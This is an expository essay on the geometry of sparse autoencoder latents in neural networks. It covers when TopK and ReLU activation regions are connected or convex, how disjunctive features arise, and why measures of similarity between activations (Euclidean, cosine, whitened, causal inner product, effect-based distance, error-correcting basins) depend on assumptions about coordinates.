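The region is at least connected if the encoder vectors $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are all different but have the same length $L$. To see why, start at any point $x$ where latent $i$ fires and move along $x + s\,w_i$, increasing $s$ from zero.

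1. The pre-activation of latent $i$ rises at the rate $w_i \cdot w_i = L^2$.
2. The pre-activation of any other latent $j$ changes at the rate $w_i \cdot w_j$. This is less than $L^2$, because two different vectors of length $L$ always have a product below $L^2$.
3. Latent $i$ therefore gains on every other latent. None of those ranked below it can overtake it, so it stays in the top $k$, and its pre-activation stays positive.
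4. Latent $i$ gains on each rival at a constant rate, so it eventually passes all those ranked above it and comes first.
5. The points where it comes first form a convex cell, because each condition $z_i > z_j$ defines a half-space and an intersection of half-spaces is convex.

Any two points in the region can now be joined by following $w_i$ from each point to the cell where latent $i$ comes first, then connecting the two paths with a straight line inside that cell. The biases can take any values because they don't affect the rates at which the latents' pre-activations change along $w_i$. The lengths of the encoder vectors could also vary somewhat, because the argument only needs $w_i \cdot w_j$ to be less than $w_i \cdot w_i$ for every other latent $j$.

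### A TopK region in two pieces

Without that condition, the region can fall apart. Take a plane with coordinates $x$ and $y$, and three latents with pre-activations

$$z_1 = y, \qquad z_2 = x + y + 1, \qquad z_3 = -x + y + 1,$$

of which the encoder keeps the top two. Where $y$ is positive, the first latent fires only if it beats or ties with one of the others. It does so against the second if $x \le -1$ and against the third if $x \ge 1$. (A rule for breaking ties settles what happens exactly on these lines.) Its region is therefore two separate pieces with a strip of width 2 between them.

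A TopK region need not be convex, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show with a counterexample in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The encoder vectors are $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so the first is shorter than the other two. Moving straight up along it raises all three pre-activations equally and never improves the first latent's rank. On the line $y = 1$, the pre-activations are $1$, $x+2$ and $-x+2$.

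A result from Budd and colleagues makes the example more intuitive. If we write the pre-activation as $z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + c_i$, with all the constants collected in $c_i$, then

$$z_i(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i\big), \qquad \alpha_i = 2c_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every latent, so the ranking depends only on the squared distance from $x$ to $w_i$, minus $\alpha_i$. The two latents with the smallest values are active. In the example, the encoder vector of a latent with $\alpha = 1$ lies between those of two latents with $\alpha = 4$. For activation vectors near the middle, the two outer latents are active. For those far to either side, the outer latent on that side ranks first and the middle latent second, because the other outer latent is too far away. The middle latent is therefore active in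 two separate regions, although nothing about the activation vectors themselves divides them into two groups.

Trained TopK encoders need not meet the equal-length condition, because developers usually fix the length of the decoder directions but not of the encoder vectors. In one set of experiments, *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) started the encoder and decoder with matching weights but let both change freely during training. Unequal lengths can split a region even when no latent has a bias of its own. For example, with $k=2$ and pre-activations $y/2$, $x+y$ and $-x+y$, the first latent fires above the horizontal axis only in two wedges, one where $x \le -y/2$ and one where $x \ge y/2$.

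This kind of competition affects latents trained on real language models. Zhang and colleagues found that latents for the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, often failed to fire on some words starting with the right letter while more specific latents fired instead, a failure known as feature absorption. In the TopK autoencoders, the letter latent's pre-activation was usually still positive in these cases, but $k$ other latents had higher ones. Such gaps don't necessarily split a region in two, but if a researcher found a TopK region in two pieces, the gap might come from competition with other latents rather than from any division in the network.

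### Two clusters in one half-space

Now suppose that texts about Socrates produce activation vectors close to $(3,0)$, texts about Los Angeles produce vectors close to $(0,3)$, and no text produces anything in between. A ReLU latent that fires where

$$x + y > 2$$

covers both clusters. Its activation region is a single half-space, but the occupied part of that region is two islands. (How large a gap must be to separate two clusters depends on the choice of distance.) The latent's activation is also the same at both centres, since $3 + 0 - 2 = 0 + 3 - 2 = 1$. Anyone who looked only at the latent's output could not tell the two topics apart.

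Half-spaces do rule out some disjunctions, because a half-space that contains two points also contains every point between them. If texts about Plato produced a third cluster at $(1.5, 1.5)$, any half-space that contained the other two centres would also contain this one. The convex hull of a set of inputs is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite sample, one ReLU latent can separate the inputs it should fire on from those it should ignore exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups do not overlap.

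This restriction becomes weak in high dimensions. If three points in a plane don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one or two of them from the rest. More generally, if $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions don't all lie in one hyperplane, a function of the form $w \cdot x + b$ can take any set of values at those points, so some half-space contains exactly the ones we choose. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, a latent could therefore fire on any selection from 4,001 tight clusters in general position, whatever their topics. A real network produces many more kinds of activation vector than that, so some combinations will be impossible, but "Socrates or Los Angeles" is unlikely to be one of them.

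Training may still discourage such a latent. With one latent for each of the two clusters above, an autoencoder would reconstruct both more accurately than with a shared direction, and each text would still activate only one latent. Whether the autoencoder learns separate latents depends on the training objective and the number of latents available, since the shape of the activation region does not rule out a shared one.

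### A half-space with split inputs behind it

A convex region can also hide a division that lies further back, in the inputs. Suppose that a network's input is a single number $x$ and that its first layer has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

A latent trained on this layer fires where $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. This region is a half-space in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so it is convex. But $h_1 + h_2$ is the absolute value of $x$, so the latent fires on two separate sets of inputs, $x < -1$ and $x > 1$.

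The layer has bent the number line at zero, sending positive inputs along one axis and negative inputs along the other. A researcher who plotted the layer's real activation vectors would see two arms inside the half-space and might suspect a disjunction. One layer later, that clue can disappear. If a neuron there computes $m = h_1 + h_2$, a latent that fires when $m > 1$ has a single unbroken ray as its activation region. Activations from real inputs can fill the whole ray, even though the inputs that make the latent fire still form two separate pieces.

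Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measured this kind of folding. They moved in a straight line from one input to another and recorded which neurons were on at each step. Each neuron in the first layer has a flat boundary, which a straight line can cross only once, so the pattern of active neurons in that layer moves steadily away from where it began. With a second layer, the pattern can move back towards its starting point, which they count as folding. In the example above, the latent acts as the second layer. Among networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, they found that larger networks showed folding on a larger share of the paths between different digits.

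A feature can activate on separate sets of inputs without being disjunctive, as with the photograph and the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. If $x$ is the difference between a room's temperature and a comfortable one, the latent detects an uncomfortable room, whether hot or cold. But the same arithmetic would also join two unrelated topics, and the region in the hidden layer would look the same.

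### Which concepts each encoder can isolate

The shape of an encoder's activation regions limits what it can separate as well as what it can join. A latent can be disjunctive because the encoder had no way to isolate one concept.

Hindupur and colleagues treat each encoder's final step as a projection, which replaces the list of pre-activations with the nearest list of an allowed kind. ReLU allows only lists without negative entries, and TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries be above zero. JumpReLU combines two such projections. The allowed set determines the shape of the activation regions, and latents can be monosemantic only if the concepts in the data have matching shapes. Each type of autoencoder therefore builds in an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts.

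| Encoder | Shape of a latent's region | What concepts must be like |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others |
| TopK | Union of pyramids whose tips meet at one point | Concepts lie at different angles from that point and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Union of flat-sided convex pieces near a learned point | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

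SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, is their own design. It gives each latent a learned point, called a prototype, and computes the squared distance from the activation vector to every prototype. It then turns these distances into activations that sum to 1, with zeros for the prototypes that are too far away. (The pyramids in the TopK row assume that latents have no biases of their own. In encoders that do have them, such as the one in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, the pieces need not meet at a point.)

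Their first experiment used six round clusters in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the centre. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but each inner one lies inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so no half-space can isolate it. They trained autoencoders with 128 latents and scored how well each latent matched a concept using F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firing that falls on the concept) with recall (the share of the concept on which the latent fires). An F1 of 1 is a perfect match.

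ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both, although the best one captured the outer cluster quite well. SpaDE latents reached 1 on each. The half-space shape of ReLU and JumpReLU regions doesn't fully explain their low scores on the inner cluster, because a half-space containing that cluster and just one outer neighbour would score about 0.67. Training evidently didn't find the best latents the architecture allows.

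*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary by the same researchers for a wider audience, states that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the encoder's geometric bounds. This seems too strong, at least for ReLU. A half-space can cover an inner cluster, but only by covering something else too, so the latent will probably fire on the concept and one or more of its neighbours. A researcher who found such a latent might conclude that the network merges these concepts, when the network keeps them in separate clusters and the encoder has merged them.

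The second experiment tested the other assumption behind TopK, that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. The data consisted of five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the clusters varying along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK autoencoders accounted for 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for the more complex clusters, and with nearly all settings they accounted for at least 80% of the variance in nearly every cluster.

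The researchers then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sentences from an artificial grammar that resembles English, and treated parts of speech as the concepts. The best SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The researchers also examined DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, using images from ten classes. SpaDE again had the most monosemantic latents, with perfect scores for a few classes, such as French horn and tench, a kind of fish.

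The artificial clusters are good evidence about the encoders, because the researchers built the data and knew the right answer. They also suit SpaDE, which works best when concepts are separated, as these were. The evidence from trained networks is harder to interpret. A latent that fires on every tench and nothing else matches a human category, but this doesn't establish that DINOv2 uses "tench" as a unit. All the concepts were also mutually exclusive, whereas a sentence can be both about Socrates and in French. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general. They also warn that it can split a concept into overly specific pieces, as it did with one cluster in the first experiment. Flat boundaries also have difficulty with concepts that curve, such as the days of the week.

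Zhang and colleagues found that a group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept that no single latent can. They counted an input as a match only if every latent in the group fired on it, so the group's region is an intersection of half-spaces, which can bound a concept on several sides. For an artificial cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.405, while a group of seven had an F1 of 0.887. A latent that looks disjunctive on its own may therefore be useful as one side of a more precise boundary.

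They also compared ReLU and TopK on ten image classes and on sentences from reviews with one to five stars. For 13 of these 15 concepts, the best ReLU result needed more than one latent. A single TopK latent had the best score overall for 12 of the 15. TopK latents may do well here because each one's activation region has extra boundaries where other latents outrank it. The precision of a TopK latent with a clean label can therefore depend on the other latents. Retraining the autoencoder with different competing latents could change the region even if the latent's own encoder vector stayed the same.

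## Why neural activations have no single correct measure of similarity

Researchers need a measure of closeness to decide whether the activation vectors that activate a latent form one cluster or two, and the encoder's formula doesn't specify one. They use several measures, which can give different answers about the same network because each rests on a different assumption about which differences between vectors matter.

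### The ugly duckling theorem

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman used luggage at an airport check-in desk to show that similarity depends on which properties we compare. A bystander might group the bags by size, shape or colour. The pilot cares more about weight, and the passengers care about destination and ownership. Which two bags are most alike therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison.

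It might seem that we could avoid choosing by counting *all* the properties that two things share. Watanabe proved in the 1960s that this makes everything equally similar. His ugly duckling theorem implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other:

1. Take $n$ things that we can tell apart, and treat every way of selecting some of them as a property. Each thing is either in a selection or out of it, so there are $2^n$ properties.
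2. Two things share a property if the selection includes both. Each of the other $n-2$ things can be in or out, so the two share $2^{n-2}$ properties.
3. This number is the same for every pair.

With two swans and a duckling, every pair shares two properties. All three pairs share "is one of these three birds". The swans also share "is a swan", while the first swan and the duckling also share "is the first swan or the duckling". If we count only the properties that select exactly $k$ of $n$ things, every pair still shares the same number, $\binom{n-2}{k-2}$.

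The theorem gives "is the first swan or the duckling" as much weight as "is a swan". Anyone who finds the swans more alike must give some properties more weight than others, and choosing a metric is one way to do that. Euclidean distance, for example, gives equal weight to each coordinate of an activation vector and no weight to anything else, such as the text that produced the vector. The theorem leaves open whether some properties matter more than others in the network's own computation. That seems plausible, since later layers respond to some differences between vectors and ignore others.

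### Comparing positions in different networks

Philosophers of mind argued about a version of this problem long before sparse autoencoders. Paul Churchland proposed that a brain or network represents a concept as a position in a space with one axis per neuron, and that concepts with similar meanings have nearby positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that we can compare positions in two people's spaces only if the spaces have the same axes. If we match axes by what they represent, Churchland's account of similar meanings already assumes that we can identify the same meaning in two people. We could match them by neuron instead, but then no two brains have the same axes.

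Matching networks neuron by neuron works badly, even when they have learned the same things. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The data had 64 features. With 32 neurons, both networks in a pair learned nearly all the features but spread them over their neurons differently. Almost every neuron's mix of features had a correlation below 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network.

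Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered Fodor and Lepore in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000) with a method that doesn't need shared axes and works for networks with different numbers of neurons. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. They trained small networks to classify colours, varying the number of hidden neurons and how the inputs encoded colour, and found that the networks developed similar patterns of distances.

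This deals with the objection about axes but relies on Euclidean distance within each network. Rotating one network's activation vectors, or scaling them all equally, would leave the correlation unchanged, but stretching them along one axis would alter it. If something in the network fixes the distances, such a stretch changes what the network represents; otherwise, it changes only our description of what the network represents.

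### Stretching a layer without changing behaviour

In a simple network, the input-output behaviour does not fix them. Suppose that a hidden layer produces the vector $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by weights $W$. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that we can apply any invertible matrix $D$ to the hidden layer and undo it in the next weights:

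$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}, \qquad W'h' = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh.$$

The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before.

For example, suppose a layer produces the activation vectors $A=(0,0)$, $B=(1,0)$ and $C=(0,2)$, and a neuron in the next layer has weights $(3,1)$. The nearest neighbour of $A$ is $B$, at a distance of 1, while $C$ is at a distance of 2. If we multiply every vector's first coordinate by 4 and divide the neuron's first weight by 4, $B$ moves to $(4,0)$ and $C$ becomes the nearest neighbour of $A$. The neuron still receives 0 from $A$, 3 from $B$ and 2 from $C$.

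Two ordinary networks could differ in this way. If the coordinates are the outputs of ReLU neurons, we can stretch the first one by multiplying that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(4z) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that the only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive factor. But rescaling neurons by different factors can still change which vectors are neighbours.

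Cain measured the effect in two trained image classifiers by inserting an invertible map before the final layer and undoing it in that layer's weights. In a small network for handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The average Jaccard overlap between each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change was 0.72 (the number in both lists divided by the number in either). For lists of ten, this means that about 16% of neighbours were replaced, not 28% as Cain states. In a network for photographs of ten kinds of object, Cain also varied the map's strength. When its largest stretch was 20 times its smallest, 37% of vectors had a new nearest neighbour, and the predictions were again identical.

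Cain chose these maps, so the percentages don't measure how much two naturally trained networks would differ. But they show that neighbour rankings can change a great deal while the output stays the same.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a theorem for models that, like language models, compute output probabilities from dot products between two sets of vectors. If two such models assign the same probabilities and their vectors are diverse enough, an invertible linear map relates their final-layer representations. A model's behaviour therefore determines which groups of final-layer activations a flat boundary can separate, but not the distances or angles between activations.

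### Which properties survive which maps

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about a network's representations should specify which maps count as only a change of description. The more maps we allow, the fewer properties we can attribute to the network itself. Each row in the table below allows fewer maps than the row above, so it keeps the properties from earlier rows and adds more.

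| Allowed maps | What they can do | What they preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Homeomorphisms | Bend and stretch the space without tearing it or gluing parts together | Whether a set is connected, and its number of pieces |
| Invertible affine maps | Rotate, shift, skew and stretch unevenly | Straight lines, half-spaces and convexity |
| Similarities | Rotate, reflect, shift and enlarge everything equally | Angles between lines, and neighbour rankings by Euclidean distance |
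| Isometries | Rotate, reflect and shift | Distances |

(Cosine similarity between activation vectors doesn't fit neatly into the table. It measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, so a shift can change it.)

Connectedness and convexity therefore seem to depend less on the metric than neighbour rankings do, but in practice they lose most of this advantage, because joining the points of a finite sample requires a cut-off distance. If we join any two vectors less than 1.5 apart, $A$ and $B$ form one cluster and $C$ is on its own. After the stretch, a cut-off of 3 joins $A$ and $C$ and leaves out $B$. The graph convexity score, a common measure of how convex a sample is, also relies on nearest neighbours.

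The latents that a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the metric because its training loss contains a squared Euclidean distance. After the stretch in the example, an error in the first coordinate counts 16 times as much, so a newly trained autoencoder might devote more latents to that coordinate. We can still describe when an existing latent fires without choosing a metric. Yao and colleagues note that after any affine map, we can adjust the encoder so that every latent fires on exactly the same inputs as before, and adjust the decoder to match.

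Angles between latents' directions also change. Suppose that a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction both point along $(1,1)$, so their cosine similarity is 1. After the stretch, the decoder direction points along $(4,1)$, but the encoder weights must become $(\frac{1}{4},1)$ to produce the same activations. Their cosine similarity falls to about 0.47, even though the latent's function has not changed.

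### How normalisation layers restrict the maps

Language models have a component that limits this freedom. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, and normalisation layers control the size of the vectors involved. The most common kind in recent models, RMSNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}},$$

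where each $g_i$ is a learned gain. The denominator is the Euclidean length of $x$ divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the network itself makes use of Euclidean length.

A network can undo a rotation after normalisation because rotations don't change a vector's length, but it can't generally undo an uneven stretch. Without its gains, RMSNorm leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged. If we first stretch that vector to $(4,1)$, RMSNorm turns it into about $(1.37, 0.34)$, and dividing the first coordinate by 4 gives $(0.34, 0.34)$, about a third of the correct size. The same steps give the correct result for $(0,1)$, because the stretch doesn't affect it. Since the error depends on the input, no fixed change to the next weights can correct it for every vector.

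*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the derivation showing that a model computes the same function if we rotate or reflect its residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it. The gains complicate this, because a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay in place and no two coordinates have identical gains throughout the model, the only rotations and reflections still allowed are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Moving the gains into the neighbouring weights makes all rotations and reflections allowed again.

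LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the coordinates' average, which singles out the direction in which they all increase equally. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), we can rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring linear layers.

Sweeney tested these rules on seven trained models by randomly relabelling their coordinates in permitted ways. The logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which is not permitted because the model uses LayerNorm, changed the logits by 105.8.

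RMSNorm provides the best argument that some metrics are partly privileged. Every rewriting of the residual stream that is compatible with RMSNorm preserves angles and neighbour rankings, so the rewriting that made $C$ closer to $A$ than $B$ no longer works there. RMSNorm also measures length from zero, which gives the origin a special role and makes cosine similarity more reasonable.

Normalisation uses the Euclidean length of a vector, but this doesn't show that Euclidean distance is the right measure of similarity. A network that uses the length of one vector need not compute the distance between two. RMSNorm gives $x$ and $2x$ the same output, so the next computation can't distinguish them, however far apart they are. Its gains then scale the coordinates unevenly, and by different amounts at each layer. Other metrics are also unchanged by rotation, so normalisation doesn't determine which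 metric is correct.

The restriction doesn't apply everywhere in a transformer, either. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. Yao and colleagues show that if only $q \cdot k$ matters, we can apply any invertible map to the queries and compensate in the keys so that the product stays the same. Many models also rotate these vectors to encode each token's position, which allows fewer maps but still lets us stretch some pairs of coordinates more than others. Angles between keys therefore depend on which of these equivalent versions of the model we use, even when angles in the residual stream don't.

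One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the distances in that network are real facts about it regardless of what a rewritten version would look like. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they think a more general conclusion requires showing that the distances are stable across training runs. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* highlights the finding that the days of the week lie on a circle in the correct order, which the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict. This is good evidence that position carries information, but weaker evidence for a particular metric, because stretching the space unevenly would turn the circle into an ellipse with the days still in order.

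### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

Euclidean distance measures how far apart two groups of vectors are in the coordinates that training produced. Using it assumes that those coordinates are equally important and that differences in vector length matter. The clusters for Socrates and Los Angeles could be far apart by this measure even if the gap lay along a direction that no later layer uses.

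Cosine similarity ignores length, so it treats $(1,0)$ and $(100,0)$ as identical. We can use it to check whether two inputs activate the same mixture of directions, but not whether they activate it equally strongly. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that rotation and uniform scaling preserve neighbour rankings by cosine similarity, but uneven stretching can change them.

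*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) blames this weakness on how people train models. Requiring every vector to have length one during training usually prevents the ambiguity, because most stretches would break that requirement. For such vectors, squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same neighbour rankings. Bouhsine warns that normalising the vectors after training doesn't work, because any uneven stretch has already distorted the angles.

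Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because stretching one axis can compensate for shrinking another. The four vectors $(\pm 0.71, \pm 0.71)$ have length one, and they still do after we multiply the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71. But this raises the cosine similarity between $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ from 0 to 0.5. The gap probably matters little when a model has many varied vectors. A bigger limitation for interpretability is that language models don't usually keep the residual stream itself at a fixed length. RMSNorm fixes the length only of the copy that the next computation uses, and then applies the gains.

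### Whitened distance

Whitening rescales activation vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the whitened distance between $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x,y)^2 = (x-y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-y).$$

Multiplying activations by an invertible matrix $D$ changes $x-y$ to $D(x-y)$ and the covariance to $D\Sigma D^{\top}$, and these changes cancel in the whitened distance. Whitened distance therefore stays the same under every invertible affine map, including the stretch that changed Euclidean distance.

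Distance after whitening can show whether two vectors are far apart relative to the ordinary variation in a layer. It gives a typical amount of variation equal weight in every direction, even where that variation is mostly noise. In Cain's digit network, the variance ranged from about 0.015 in the least variable direction to 36.6 in the most variable, so whitening stretched the least variable direction about 49 times as much as the most variable one. The distance also depends on the texts in the sample, so adding a large amount of computer code could change the distance between two sentences about Socrates.

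Whitened distances stay the same under any invertible affine map. Such a map can turn any triangle into any other, so if we whiten $A$, $B$ and $C$ using only those three vectors, they end up equally far apart. The same happens to any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions that don't all lie in one hyperplane. This is close to a geometric version of the ugly duckling theorem, since a measure that favours no description of the points gives no basis for calling some pairs more alike than others. Whitening is informative only when the sample contains many more vectors than the layer has dimensions.

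### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to derive a metric from how concepts vary in language. They considered the last step of a language model, where it compares a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the context $x$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

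If we multiply the word vectors by an invertible matrix and adjust the context vectors to compensate, every probability stays the same. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect the ordinary angles between vectors to be meaningful.

To choose a geometry, Park and colleagues added the principle that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. They call such concepts causally separable. For example, language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not causally separable, because one word can't undergo both.

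An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues call one that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular a causal inner product. Finding it directly would require a huge list of concepts, so they assumed that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any concept causally separable from it. This led them to

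$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The causal inner product is therefore a form of whitening, with the sample fixed by the vocabulary.

The principle doesn't determine a unique inner product. An inner product in $d$ dimensions has $\frac{1}{2}d(d+1)$ adjustable numbers, and making $d$ concepts perpendicular fixes only $\frac{1}{2}d(d-1)$ of them, leaving $d$ free. Park and colleagues chose the simplest option and acknowledged that they had no principle for preferring it.

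They tested the result on LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta, with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen" aligned with a common direction much more closely than the differences between random pairs did. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another, and the exceptions were often related concepts, such as those about verbs. The inner product also predicted useful interventions. When Park and colleagues added the male-to-female direction to the context "Long live the", the model's most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", but the relative probability of "king" and "King" did not change.

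The near-perpendicular concepts are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, and Yao and colleagues note that whitening can itself produce the pattern. The steering results are better evidence because they depend on what the model does.

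The causal inner product can help us determine whether two concept directions are related or can vary separately. It assumes we already have a list of concepts and know which can vary separately, so it can't independently establish that a feature is natural. Park and colleagues also didn't extend it to the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train sparse autoencoders.

### Distance by effect

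We can avoid choosing coordinates by treating two activation vectors as close when the network does nearly the same thing with both. The neuron with weights $(3,1)$ receives 0 from $A$, 3 from $B$ and 2 from $C$. If only this neuron takes input from the layer, $C$ is closer to $A$ than $B$ is. This remains true after the stretch because the neuron still receives the same numbers.

Yao and colleagues work out such a distance for the keys in an attention head. If $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the queries that the model actually produces, then

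$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q \cdot k_1 - q \cdot k_2)^2\big] = (k_1-k_2)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[qq^{\top}]\,(k_1-k_2).$$

This distance is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces another. Transforming the keys doesn't change it if the queries are transformed to compensate. Yao and colleagues contrast it with KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different keys in two versions of a model that compute the same function, whereas a rule based on this distance would discard the same keys in both.

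The causal inner product has a similar interpretation for contexts. The matching geometry on context vectors gives the squared distance $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$. This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the change in each word's logit when one context replaces the other. Two contexts are far apart in this geometry if they favour different words.

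A researcher could measure how similar two activation vectors at an intermediate layer are by replacing one with the other, running the rest of the model and comparing the next-word probabilities. The result depends on the surrounding text and on which effects the researcher measures. Two vectors might lead to the same next word but to different text ten words later, so they would be close by one measure and far apart by another.

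We can test whether a latent has one causal role by measuring the distance between activations by their effects. If the vectors for "Los Angeles" and "LA" have the same effects everywhere, the distance between them is zero, and multiple realisation disappears by definition. This helps if we want to know what the network uses as a unit. But it presupposes that sameness of effect is what matters, so a single cluster under this metric wouldn't be independent evidence that a feature's geometry matches its causal role.

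### Error-correcting basins

A metric tells us how far apart two vectors are, but not how large a gap must be to separate two groups. A network might supply such boundaries itself if its layers pushed some activation vectors together and others apart. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for this in several open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method was as follows:

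1. Take an activation vector and trace a circle through it, centred on the origin. Every point on the circle has the same length as the original vector.
2. Pass each point through a block of one or more of the model's layers.
3. Measure how fast the output moves as the point travels around the circle. Where it moves slowly, the layers are squeezing nearby points together. Where it moves quickly, they are spreading them apart.

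A basin is a section where the output changes slowly, with sections around it where the output changes faster. If a circle passes through two activation vectors and the output changes faster between them, a barrier separates their basins. In many of the experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text because they expected the feedforward layers to produce most of this effect and wanted to isolate them from attention.

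Finlayson and colleagues compared vectors from real text with artificial ones. One artificial set came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. Barriers usually separated pairs of real vectors, whereas pairs of artificial vectors tended to share a basin. They then used barrier height to distinguish 128 new real pairs from artificial ones. The score was the probability that a real pair has the higher barrier, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the Gaussian set, the score was 0.963 for Llama 3.1, 0.984 for OLMo 3 and 0.938 for Qwen 3. Whitening depends only on the covariance, so it would treat these real and artificial vectors alike. The layers therefore respond to structure that whitening misses.

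Some basins correspond to recognisable features. Finlayson and colleagues averaged Llama's activation vectors for Wikipedia text in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as directions. Each language's vectors fell into a separate basin, and the English basin was the largest. When they moved a vector from the English basin to the Chinese one, the model's most likely next token changed to a Chinese one.

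They then tested whether the basins were useful for steering. The usual method adds the English-to-Chinese direction at the same strength to every vector. They instead chose a strength for each vector that would land it at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of English web text, the best fixed strength produced Chinese 74.8% of the time and other scripts 8.2%. Aiming for the basin gave 77.9% and 6.6%, and an ideal choice of strength for each token would have given 82.4% and 3.9%. The gain over the best fixed strength is modest, but it suggests that the basins affect what the model does and aren't just a by-product of the measurement.

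In a separate demonstration, they asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved only the activation vector for the first token of its reply into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the vectors for later tokens tended to fall into the refusal basin without further steering.

These boundaries are less arbitrary than a researcher's chosen cut-off, but they still depend on a metric. Finlayson and colleagues used Euclidean length to draw the circles and to measure speed. Rotating the residual stream would leave the basins unchanged, but measuring speed with a whitened distance could move them or change their depth. The basins' location also depends on the layers in the block and the directions of the circle.

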